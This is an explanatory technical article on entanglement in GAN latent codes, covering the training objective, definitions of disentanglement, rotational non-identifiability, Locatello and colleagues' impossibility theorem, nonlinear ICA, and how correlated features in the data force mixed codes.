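# Why GAN latent variables end up entangled, and what disentanglement methods have and have not fixed

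## What a latent code is and what it means for it to be entangled

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Each image starts as a list of random numbers, the latent code, which a neural network turns into pixels. The same list always gives the same image, so a user can change a feature of the image by changing numbers in the list. But in most GANs no single number corresponds to hair length, age or the angle of the head, and changing one number changes several features at once. Researchers call such a code entangled, and many have tried to disentangle it.

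### The two networks and their objective

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, takes a latent code z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image x, which may be a real photograph or one of G's, and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1: an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts both networks on one quantity, V, in opposite directions:

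$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = V_{\text{real}} + V_{\text{fake}}$$

$$V_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\log D(x)], \qquad V_{\text{fake}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average. The first term, V_real, averages log D(x) over real images, drawn from the data distribution p_data. Its highest value is 0, reached when D gives every real image a 1. The second term, V_fake, draws codes z from a fixed distribution p_z, turns each into an image and averages log(1 − D(G(z))). It is highest when D gives every generated image a 0. Training alternates between a few steps that change D to raise the sum and one step that changes G to lower it. G can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that D scores highly. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does.

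They also worked out where the game ends if both networks have unlimited capacity. For a fixed G, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_g is the distribution of the images that G produces. Putting this back into V leaves

$$-\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and it equals zero only when they are the same. A generator therefore gets the best score when its images occur exactly as often as they do in the real data. The latent code no longer appears in the formula, so G's score depends only on how often it produces each image. A generator that returned the same flawless face for every code would score badly because all the other faces would be missing. But two generators that produced the same faces with the same frequencies would score equally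 well, even if one had a scrambled code and the other a tidy one.

The usual metric for a finished GAN, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), also compares sets of images. It passes real (r) and generated (g) images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features: ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^{1/2}), where lower is better. FID does not measure how the latent code is laid out.

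By 2026 diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, had replaced GANs as the leading method of image generation. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) ranks diffusion-based systems ahead at following written instructions, but still recommends GANs where one-pass speed or fine control through the latent code matters more. Image quality is close. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports an FID (lower is better) of 1.56 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for a GAN that runs its generator once per image. The best diffusion model in its comparison scores 1.13 but needs 500 network passes.

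### Codes, factors and traversals

In most image GANs, the code is a vector of independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written z ~ N(0, I). The latent space is the set of all possible codes. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) examined face generators whose codes have 512 coordinates. In these generators, nearby codes give similar faces, and moving in a straight line from one code to another changes the face gradually. The coordinates have no meaning before training, and any meaning they have afterwards is a by-product of training G to match the data.

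A factor of variation is a feature that differs across the images, such as pose, expression, age, hair length or the presence of glasses in images of faces. What counts as a factor depends partly on the purpose. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) distinguish factors, which are relevant to the task, from nuisances, which are not, so the background of a portrait could be either.

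A latent traversal shows what a coordinate does by changing it step by step, holding the rest fixed, and lining up the resulting images. It also works for any other direction in the space. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) ran a traversal on an ordinary GAN for handwritten digits, stepping one input through its ten settings, and the digits changed in ways that had no clear meaning. They argue that this happens because the GAN objective does not restrict how the generator uses its noise, so the generator can spread one feature over many coordinates.

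A code is entangled when moving one coordinate or direction changes several factors. Shen and colleagues, for example, took a GAN trained on celebrity portraits, generated 500,000 faces, and used a classifier to rate each one for glasses, age, gender, smile and pose. For each attribute, they fitted a flat boundary in the latent space between the codes of the highest-rated faces and those of the lowest-rated. To edit an attribute, they replaced z with z + αn, where n is the direction perpendicular to its boundary and a larger α makes the edit stronger. When they added glasses this way, the face's age and gender changed too.

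They measured the mixing by comparing the directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the glasses direction had a similarity of 0.38 with "older" and 0.52 with "male", but −0.04 with head pose. Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which factors are compared, since glasses can be separate from pose but mixed with age in the same latent space.

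The most obvious reason to want separated codes is editing, such as putting glasses on a face without ageing it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentGandr* that a tool with one slider per coordinate is hopeless when hundreds of coordinates interact. Separated codes also let a person see what a model has learned, since each coordinate or direction then stands for something nameable. They help in finding biases too. When adding glasses also makes a face older and more male, the change matches the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. A developer who can see that link can try to break it. Researchers also hoped that separated codes would make later learning tasks easier, but this has been less successful. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* that generative approaches have not consistently delivered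 representations useful for such tasks.

Two kinds of derivative matrix describe how the image changes in a very short traversal. The Jacobian contains the first derivatives ∂G_i/∂z_j, which measure how fast output pixel i changes as coordinate j moves. Its column j is in effect a picture of everything that coordinate j alters. For a colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels and a code of 512 numbers, the Jacobian has about 1.6 billion entries, so methods that use it have to estimate it. The Hessian contains the second derivatives ∂²G_i/∂z_j∂z_k, with one matrix per output pixel. These measure how much the effect of coordinate j depends on the value of coordinate k. For example, if one coordinate adds glasses and a second determines whether their frames are thick or thin, the entry for that pair is not zero.

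### Coordinates and directions

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the fitted boundary determines the glasses direction, which need not line up with any of the latent space's 512 coordinates. This matters because people use "disentangled" for two different achievements.

Suppose a toy generator has two coordinates and draws faces that differ only in hair length and pose, with

hair length = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and pose = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

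Raising z₁ by one unit changes both hair length and pose, by about 0.71 each, and so does raising z₂. The code therefore looks entangled when either coordinate is traversed alone. But raising z₁ and z₂ by equal amounts changes only hair length, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes only pose.

Axis-aligned disentanglement means that each coordinate controls one factor. Direction-level disentanglement means that for each factor, some straight direction, not necessarily a coordinate axis, controls that factor alone. Any code with the first property also has the second, since a coordinate axis is itself a direction. The toy code has only the second. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, use the stricter sense and require each dimension to control one attribute and each attribute to be controlled by one dimension. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018),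 in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, use the looser sense, describing the common goal as a space made of linear subspaces that each control one factor. Their definition also allows a factor such as hair colour to take up more than one dimension.

A code can fail both tests. Suppose the toy example instead has hair length = z₁ and pose = z₂ + z₁². Moving along z₂ still changes only the pose, but no straight direction changes only the hair length. Any straight move that changes z₁ also turns the head, by an amount that depends on the starting point, so lengthening the hair without changing the pose requires following a curve.

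Methods that reach the second kind of disentanglement often get credit for the first. Shen and colleagues conclude that well-trained generators learn a disentangled representation "after linear transformations", a qualification that is easy to drop when repeating the result. To fix the glasses problem, they take the glasses direction n₁ and subtract the part that lies along the age direction n₂, which gives n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. Once they have removed the gender part in the same way, moving along the resulting direction adds glasses to their example faces without changing age or gender. The generator is unchanged. The separation already existed in the latent space, but using it required a classifier for each attribute, fitted boundaries and the subtraction.

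If a latent code is axis-aligned, a person can find the coordinate that controls an attribute by trying them one at a time. Wu and colleagues report that single channels of W, the intermediate latent space of the StyleGAN family of generators, usually affect several attributes each, even though earlier work had found straight directions in W that control a chosen attribute. Whether W counts as disentangled therefore depends on whether the term requires a separate coordinate for each attribute or only a straight direction.

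### Competing definitions

Researchers differ on several distinctions, including the one between coordinates and directions. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) observed that the field had no generally agreed definition of disentanglement. They proposed a formal one based on symmetry, in which a representation should split into parts in the same way as the transformations of the world. Six years later, Almudévar and Ortega wrote that there was still no widely agreed definition.

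The most cited definition of disentanglement requires that a change in one coordinate change one factor and leave the others alone. Another requires the reverse, that a change in one factor show up in only one coordinate. If two coordinates both control hair length and nothing else, the code meets the first definition but not the second. A third approach lists three properties: each coordinate should capture at most one factor (modularity), each factor should be captured by one coordinate (compactness), and the code as a whole should keep all the relevant information about the factors (explicitness).

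Almudévar and Ortega object that all of these assume independent factors, which real factors rarely are. In their example, a coordinate that stores only a fruit's shape also carries information about its colour, because a banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow. Similarly, if older people wear glasses more often, a coordinate that stores only whether a face has glasses still carries some information about age, and a test that demands no information about age would wrongly fail it. They instead propose testing whether a coordinate gives no further information about the other factors once the value of its own factor is known. In symbols, I(Z_j ; Ỹ_i | Y_i) = 0, where I is mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), Z_j is the coordinate, Y_i is its factor and Ỹ_i is the other factors.

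Under Cunningham's definition, an encoder, a function that maps images back to codes, disentangles the data if the codes have statistically independent coordinates. Taken alone, this definition is far too easy for a GAN to satisfy. The coordinates of z are independent by construction, so if G matched the data exactly and could be inverted, its inverse would satisfy the definition however badly it mixed glasses with age. Cunningham acknowledges that, without extra constraints, infinitely many codes can produce the same data distribution, so the true factors cannot be identified from the data alone.

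*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) replaces independence with orthogonal influence. Under this criterion, two concepts can be separate even if they tend to occur together, as long as they change the data in perpendicular directions. Glasses and age would nearly meet it, since glasses mostly change the pixels around the eyes and age changes skin and hair over the whole face, but the two overlap where there are wrinkles behind the frames.

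## Why the training objective cannot tell separated codes from mixed ones

With an ideal discriminator, a generator's score depends only on how often it produces each image. Suppose G is a trained generator and f is a function that rearranges the latent codes so that f(z) has the same distribution as z. The generator G′(z) = G(f(z)) then produces the same images as G, equally often, but from different codes. Its training score and FID are therefore the same as G's, and the same discriminator is the best response to both. This is true even if each latent coordinate controls one factor in G and all of them in G′.

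### Rotating a Gaussian code

A toy generator with two coordinates is enough to show this. Its faces differ only in hair length and pose, and its code is as tidy as possible: hair length = z₁ and pose = z₂. The coordinates are independent standard normal variables, so their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

The sum z₁² + z₂² is the squared distance from the origin. The density depends on nothing else, so turning the whole plane about the origin leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees is the function

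$$f(z) = \left( \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}} \right)$$

Each of the two new numbers has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So f(z) is again a pair of independent standard normals, and the generator G′(z) = G(f(z)) has

hair length = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and pose = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

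G′ is the mixed generator of the previous section, in which each coordinate changes both factors, except that the head turns the other way. G produces the face with hair length 0.71 and pose −0.71 from the code (0.71, −0.71), and G′ produces it from (1, 0). Both codes lie at distance 1 from the origin, where the density is about 0.097, so the two generators produce this face equally often. The same is true of every other face.

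Rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees mixes their factors most evenly, but other angles mix them too. After a 10-degree rotation, a coordinate would keep 98% of its effect on hair length and gain 17% of the other coordinate's effect on pose, with no change in the training objective. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep one factor per coordinate. With 512 coordinates, a rotation has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free angles.

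After a rotation, single coordinates no longer control single attributes, but straight directions still do. Other functions can mix the attributes along every straight direction too. One such function turns each code in the plane about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Each code stays on its own circle, where the density is constant, so the distribution doesn't change. But codes that used to differ only in hair length now lie along a spiral, and no straight direction changes hair length alone.

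Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) describe the general case in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, drawing on earlier work by Buchholz and colleagues. A smooth function can slide points along surfaces of equal density without changing the density, so even someone who knew the exact density of the factors could not recover the factors. Similarly, a GAN's designer chooses the density of the code, but that choice does not determine what any coordinate controls.

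### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no number of tosses will distinguish them.

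Researchers use a slightly looser definition for factors of variation, counting them as identifiable if the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling each one separately. A hair-length slider is just as useful if it is the seventh slider rather than the third, or if it runs from long to short. A rotation does matter, because it makes one slider control two factors.

The problem is older than GANs. Factor analysis, a classical statistical method, explains observed variables as linear mixtures of a few hidden Gaussian ones, and statisticians have long known that rotating the hidden variables doesn't change the fit. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a counting argument. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully described by its covariances, of which n variables have about n²/2, while the matrix that mixes n hidden variables into n observed ones has n² entries. For n = 512, that gives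 131,328 known numbers for 262,144 unknown ones. The difference, 130,816, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in 512 dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that GANs have the same problem because they use Gaussian codes. So do variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models that train an encoder alongside the generator.

The effect appears when the same model is trained more than once. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained latent variable models from scratch on measurements of gene activity. The clusters of cells came out much the same, but the distances between clusters changed from run to run. Instead of comparing coordinates, the researchers suggest measuring the distance between two codes as the length of the shortest path between their outputs, passing only through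 outputs the model can produce. Under mild conditions, mainly that different codes give different outputs, this distance is the same in every equivalent model. This helps a biologist who wants to know which cells are alike, but it is much less useful for editing a portrait, because the distance between two faces doesn't identify which slider adds glasses.

### The impossibility theorem

With uniform codes instead of Gaussian ones, a rotation can change the distribution. If each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, the codes fill a square, and turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the training objective can still have the same value for separated and mixed codes when the generator can be any nonlinear function.

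Their Theorem 1 concerns a code z with d > 1 coordinates and a factorised density, p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), which means that the coordinates are independent. For any such code, there are infinitely many bijective functions f from the support of z to itself that satisfy both of these conditions:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ in the support of } z$$

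The support is the set of codes that can occur. A bijective function pairs codes one to one, leaving none out, and "almost everywhere" allows exceptions with total probability zero. The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z), which is the meaning of "completely entangled" in the theorem. The condition on the probabilities means that z and f(z) have the same distribution.

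The proof builds f by turning the code into a Gaussian one, rotating it and turning it back.

The construction first applies gᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ), which replaces each coordinate with its rank, so a value higher than 90% of draws becomes 0.9. Whatever distribution the coordinate had, its rank is uniform between 0 and 1. Next, hᵢ(v) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ), where ψ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, replaces each rank with the standard normal value of that rank. Neither step mixes coordinates, and the result h(g(z)) is a vector of independent standard normals.

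The mixing comes from a matrix A, which can be any orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) with no zero entries. To show that such matrices exist for every d, Locatello and colleagues pick a number α between 0 and 0.5 and form a vector v whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1−α)/(d−1)). The matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ is orthogonal and has no zeros, and each α gives a different one. (It is strictly a reflection, but a reflection preserves the Gaussian for the same reason as a rotation.) Since A h(g(z)) is again a vector of independent standard normals, reversing the first two steps returns it to the original distribution. The whole function is

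$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\, h(g(u)))\big)$$

By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ multiplied and divided by slopes of g and h. These slopes are non-zero except on a set of probability zero, so the same is true of every derivative, as the theorem requires. If the code is already Gaussian, g and h cancel and f is just the matrix A.

For example, a code with two uniform coordinates might be (0.9, 0.5). These are already ranks, and the matching bell-curve values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating this point 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (0.91, 0.91), which converts back to ranks of (0.82, 0.82). Lowering only the first coordinate to 0.5 gives the code (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0, 0) on the bell curve, stays there when rotated, and converts back to (0.5, 0.5). Changing one input has moved both outputs from 0.82 to 0.5, although the outputs are still independent and uniform.

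If a GAN has a perfect generator G with one factor per coordinate, then G(f(z)) is an equally perfect generator in which every coordinate affects every factor. Locatello and colleagues make the same argument for methods that learn a representation r(x) of an image x. If such a method separates the factors perfectly with respect to z, the same images could also have come from a model whose true factors are f(z), and r(x) is completely entangled with respect to those. The method receives only images, so it cannot determine which model produced them, however many images it receives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, contrasts this with learning from labelled examples, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier becomes reliable as the data grow without limit.

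However, "completely entangled" can describe a very slight mixture. With 512 Gaussian coordinates and α = 0.25, the matrix A leaves the second coordinate with 99.7% of its effect on its own factor and adds a 0.3% effect on the third, which nobody would notice in a traversal. But the proof allows any orthogonal matrix without zeros, including one for 512 coordinates whose entries are all +0.044 or −0.044, so that each coordinate affects all 512 factors by the same amount. The objective has the same value for both of these mixed codes as for the separated one.

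### The older result on independent components

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not surprise readers familiar with independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as four voices from four microphones that each pick up all the speakers. When the mixing is linear, this works if at most one source is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves are, so an analyst can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations. If all the sources are Gaussian, every combination is equally Gaussian, and this search cannot identify the sources.

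When the mixing can be nonlinear, even non-Gaussian sources are out of reach. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there is always an infinity of solutions unless one limits the mixing functions, and showed how to construct whole families of them. They were generalising a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take two observed variables x₁ and x₂, keep x₁, and replace x₂ by

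$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

Let x₁ be a person's height and x₂ their weight. The formula replaces weight with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the new variable is independent of height. An analyst could therefore conclude that the data's two independent sources are height and weight-for-height. Another could start from weight and conclude that they are weight and height-for-weight, and a third could start from the sum of the two. All three would have independent components that reproduce the data perfectly. A GAN trained on heights and weights could learn the reverse of any of these procedures, using one noise variable for the starting quantity and the other for the percentile. As *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes, the construction yields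 independent components even when the true sources were not independent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the 2019 theorem a slight variation on Darmois's result. Locatello (2021), in his thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, replies in effect that Darmois's result constructs alternative solutions, while the 2019 theorem shows specifically that the alternatives are completely entangled with each other. The 2019 theorem also allows noise in the observations and does not require them to have the same number of dimensions as the code. The difference in dimensions matters for image GANs, whose codes have a few hundred numbers and whose images have millions.

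### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 proves that an equally good mixed generator exists, but not that training will find it. The theorem allows any generator, while a real GAN has a fixed architecture and is trained by a particular procedure on a particular set of photographs. A network of limited size might be unable to compute G(f(z)) for a complicated f, or training might reach it much less often than G.

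This gives little protection against rotations. Many image generators begin by multiplying the code by a matrix of weights W. For a rotation A, replacing W by WA gives a network of the same size that computes G(Az). If the starting weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, as is common, W and WA are equally likely starting points. Plain gradient descent preserves the relation between them at every step, so training would reach the generator with separated codes and any rotated copy with equal probability. Adam, the optimiser used for many GANs, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the exact symmetry, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour axes that match hair length and pose.

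The theorem also assumes a factorised code. The usual Gaussian code is factorised, and Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold without this assumption.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning separated factors without labels requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, on both the model and the data. Suppose a designer makes a generator prefer coordinates that change separate regions of the image. That preference could single out one code among the infinitely many equivalent ones, but it may well not be the code with one coordinate for hair length and one for pose, because turning a head also moves the hair. The model's preference therefore has to match how the photographs actually vary. They also trained more than 12,000 models, mostly to test how far the preferences in existing methods go, and found no reliable way to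 identify the well-separated ones without labels.

Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and looked for assumptions that get around it. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that factors become identifiable when the data form a time series, or when an extra observed variable, such as which country each measurement came from, shifts the distribution of the factors. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the 1999 result and relies on extra variables of this kind. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that if the density of the factors has sudden jumps that line up with the axes, a smooth function cannot erase the jumps, so an analyst can recover which interval each factor falls in, though not its exact value. This result does not help with the standard GAN code, because a Gaussian density has no jumps.

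*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* presents its result as a challenge to the impossibility claim. It proves that factors meeting its criterion of perpendicular influence are identifiable, under some further technical conditions. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which places no restriction on the generator. The criterion is an inductive bias of the sort that Locatello and colleagues asked for, but whether photographs satisfy it is an open question. The version of the result for independent factors also allows at most one factor to be Gaussian, whereas every latent coordinate in a standard GAN is Gaussian.

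The objective of an ordinary GAN includes none of these assumptions. Three years before the theorem, Chen and colleagues wrote in the InfoGAN paper that "it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations". They noted that the objective does not require the generator to use all of its input. A generator could ignore one coordinate and score just as well, as long as the other coordinates supplied enough variety.

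## Why correlated features in the data force a mixed code

Even if training could pick the separated code out of all the equally good rearrangements, a GAN trained on photographs would still have to mix some features, because features in photographs are correlated. For example, women have long hair more often than men do, and a generator that gave sex and hair length each its own independent coordinate could not reproduce that pattern. Separating correlated features therefore makes the training score worse, whereas rotating a Gaussian code leaves it unchanged.

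### Independent coordinates produce independent features

Let A and B be two features of a generated image, and suppose that A depends only on coordinate z₁ and B only on coordinate z₂, so that A = a(z₁) and B = b(z₂). The coordinates are independent draws, so for any sets of values S and T,

$$P(A \in S,\ B \in T) = P(a(z_1) \in S)\; P(b(z_2) \in T) = P(A \in S)\; P(B \in T)$$

A and B are therefore independent too, however complicated a and b are, and even if each uses a group of coordinates, as long as the groups don't overlap. But if the generated images match the photographs, A and B must be as correlated in them as in the photographs. So when two features are correlated in the data, a generator that matches the data must have at least one coordinate that affects both.

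For example, suppose half the faces in a training set are men, and 10% of the men and 70% of the women have long hair, which makes 40% overall. A generator with separate coordinates for sex and hair length can get both totals right, but not the combinations:

| Face | Share of photographs | Share from a separated code |
|---|---|---|
| Man, long hair | 5% | 20% |
| Man, short hair | 45% | 30% |
| Woman, long hair | 35% | 20% |
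| Woman, short hair | 15% | 30% |

The discriminator can use these differences even if every face looks perfect. The best discriminator gives a long-haired man a score of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2 and a long-haired woman 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20) = 0.64, so the generator can lower the objective V by making fewer long-haired men and more long-haired women. With the separated code, V is about −1.28, above its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.39. To reach that minimum, the generator has to tie hair length to sex.

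Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version for models that maximise the likelihood of the data, as VAEs approximately do. They assume that the code's coordinates are independent, that the true factors are not, and that some smooth, invertible function f* turns the distribution of the factors into that of the code. If each coordinate of f* depended on only one factor, the factors would have to be independent, which contradicts the assumption. A separated model must therefore use a different function, and its average log-likelihood falls short of the maximum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true distribution of the factors and the model's. So separated codes can never reach the best score when the factors are correlated, although they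 tie with mixed codes when the factors are independent.

In the hair example, the shortfall is at least 0.21 nats (natural-log units) per image, the mutual information between sex and hair length. This penalty is small, and other biases built into a model could plausibly outweigh it when a correlation is weak.

### The mixing can move but not disappear

A generator can exactly match all four shares of photographs in the hair example with two independent codes, u₁ and u₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. The face is a man if u₁ is below 0.5. The hair is long if u₂ is below 0.1 for a man, or below 0.7 for a woman.

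Changing u₂ alone can change the hair but never the sex. Changing u₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a man into a woman, and what happens to the hair depends on u₂:

- Below 0.1, the hair is long on both sides.
- Between 0.1 and 0.7, a short-haired man becomes a long-haired woman.
- Above 0.7, the hair is short on both sides.

The middle range contains 60% of faces, so u₁ changes hair length as well as sex for 60% of faces.

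A designer who wanted u₁ to control only sex could decide the hair first instead, making it long if u₂ is below 0.4. Men make up 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of the long-haired faces and 0.45/0.60 = 75% of the short-haired ones. The face is therefore male if u₁ is below 0.125 when the hair is long, or below 0.75 when it is short. With this code u₁ changes only sex, but moving u₂ across 0.4 changes sex as well as hair whenever u₁ is between 0.125 and 0.75, which is true of 62.5% of faces.

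Rearranging the thresholds doesn't help. If u₁ alone decides sex, the values of u₂ that give long hair must cover 10% of the range for men and 70% for women. The two sets therefore differ on at least 60% of the range, and on more if the men's set does not lie inside the women's set. The two orders are a yes-or-no version of Darmois's construction for height and weight, and neither gives each feature its own coordinate.

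### What remains possible with straight directions

This argument rules out axis-aligned disentanglement, but a weaker kind can survive. Suppose that femininity of appearance and hair length vary continuously, each as a standard bell curve, with a correlation of ρ. A generator with Gaussian codes can produce them as

femininity = z₁ and hair length = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂.

With ρ = 0.84, and "long" meaning the longest 40% of hair, this reproduces the example's 10% and 70%. Moving z₁ changes both features. But moving along the direction (0.30, −0.46) raises femininity and leaves hair length unchanged, because the contributions of z₁ and z₂ to hair length cancel. So each feature has its own straight direction, though the two directions are not perpendicular.

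Shen, Gu and colleagues separated glasses from age with a subtraction that gives this direction when applied to (1, 0), the direction in which femininity rises fastest, and (0.84, 0.55), the direction in which hair length rises fastest. After the subtraction, a step that used to raise femininity by 1 raises it by 1 − ρ² = 0.30, and at ρ = 0.99 it would raise it by only 0.02. A user can compensate with larger steps, but these lead to codes far from the origin, which training rarely sampled.

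### Combinations that never occur

The Gaussian example contains faces with every combination of features, though some combinations are rare. Karras and colleagues considered training data in which one combination, such as long-haired men, is missing. The probability of each combination of factors in Z, the input space, has to match its density in the data, so no region of Z may produce a long-haired man. But a Gaussian code has no gaps, so the generator has to spread the remaining combinations over the whole space, which bends the lines along which a factor stays constant.

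For instance, let masculinity and hair length each run from 0 to 1, with faces spread evenly over all combinations except those where both are above 0.5. Two thirds of the faces then have masculinity below 0.5. Let u₁ set masculinity by rank, and let u₂ set hair length as a fraction of the range available at that masculinity. With u₂ at 0.8, hair length stays at 0.8 until u₁ reaches two thirds, then drops to 0.4. A neural network computes a continuous function and cannot make this jump, so it has to shorten the hair gradually, which distorts the positions of nearby faces. No path through the latent space leads from a long-haired woman to a man with equally long hair, because no code produces him.

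Karras and colleagues gave this argument as an illustration, with a drawing of the warped space, and used it to motivate W, whose distribution the designer does not fix. They added in a footnote that the artificial datasets built for disentanglement research contain every combination of factors equally often, "thus hiding the problem". Träuble and colleagues make the same criticism of five popular datasets, including dSprites (simple moving shapes) and Shapes3D (rendered objects in a room). Good results on those datasets show only that a method can handle independent factors.

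Träuble and colleagues then introduced correlations into such sets and trained 4,260 VAEs, 2,880 of them without labels. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger camera angles. They scored how well the same coordinates predicted both factors in a pair. At the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38 on average, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Their score fell to 0.26 and 0.13 as the correlation weakened, and to 0.08 without it. In models trained on strongly correlated data, changing one coordinate typically moved the output along the line of correlation, increasing size and angle together, and changing another moved it across that line.

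The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets, with 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on images of a robot arm. The usual disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. A model trained on the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D could still reconstruct small-angle images of large objects, even though they had essentially zero probability in its training data. All the models were VAEs with ten-dimensional codes, so the numbers may not carry over to GANs, though the independence argument does.

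### Labels do not remove the conflict

Labels can specify which coordinate should represent which feature, but they cannot make correlated features independent. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied models whose loss combines a term for matching the data with a penalty, weighted by λ, for disagreeing with the labels. When the features are correlated but the codes are independent, only a mixed encoder can bring the matching term to zero. The mixed solution therefore has the lower total loss unless λ exceeds a threshold that nobody can estimate in practice, and setting λ very high makes the generative part hard to train.

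Similarly, *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that an encoder cannot represent correlated factors in independent parts of its code, even when every factor is labelled, and that forcing independence lowers performance. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) still treats this as an open problem for supervised methods, for example when people's habits link their activities to their identities in the data.

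Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, trained StyleGAN2, a later version of Karras and colleagues' generator, on photographs of healthy retinas. They wanted one part of the code to hold the patient's ethnicity, another the camera model, and a third everything else about the patient. Hospitals differ in both their cameras and their patients, so ethnicity and camera model can be correlated. In an encoder trained without a generator, the ethnicity part predicted the camera 44% above chance, almost as well as the camera part did (47%). Penalizing statistical dependence between the parts reduced this leakage.

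In the GAN, where the leakage was smaller to begin with, the penalty cut camera prediction from the ethnicity part by 7%, but Indian patients and one Canon camera still fell into the same clusters. A stronger penalty can also remove the information a part is meant to hold. In a companion test on age and camera, again with the encoder alone, quadrupling the penalty's initial weight made the age part lose most of its information about age.

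One way to avoid a mixed code is to drop the requirement that its coordinates be independent. Shen, Liu and colleagues draw the code from a causal model. In the hair example, the model would sample sex first, then hair length with a probability that depends on sex. The generator receives both values, so each can control one feature while the two stay correlated. This requires some labelled examples and at least a known causal order. *CAD-VAE* (2025) instead adds a separate code for the information that two attributes share, which isolates the mixing but does not remove it.

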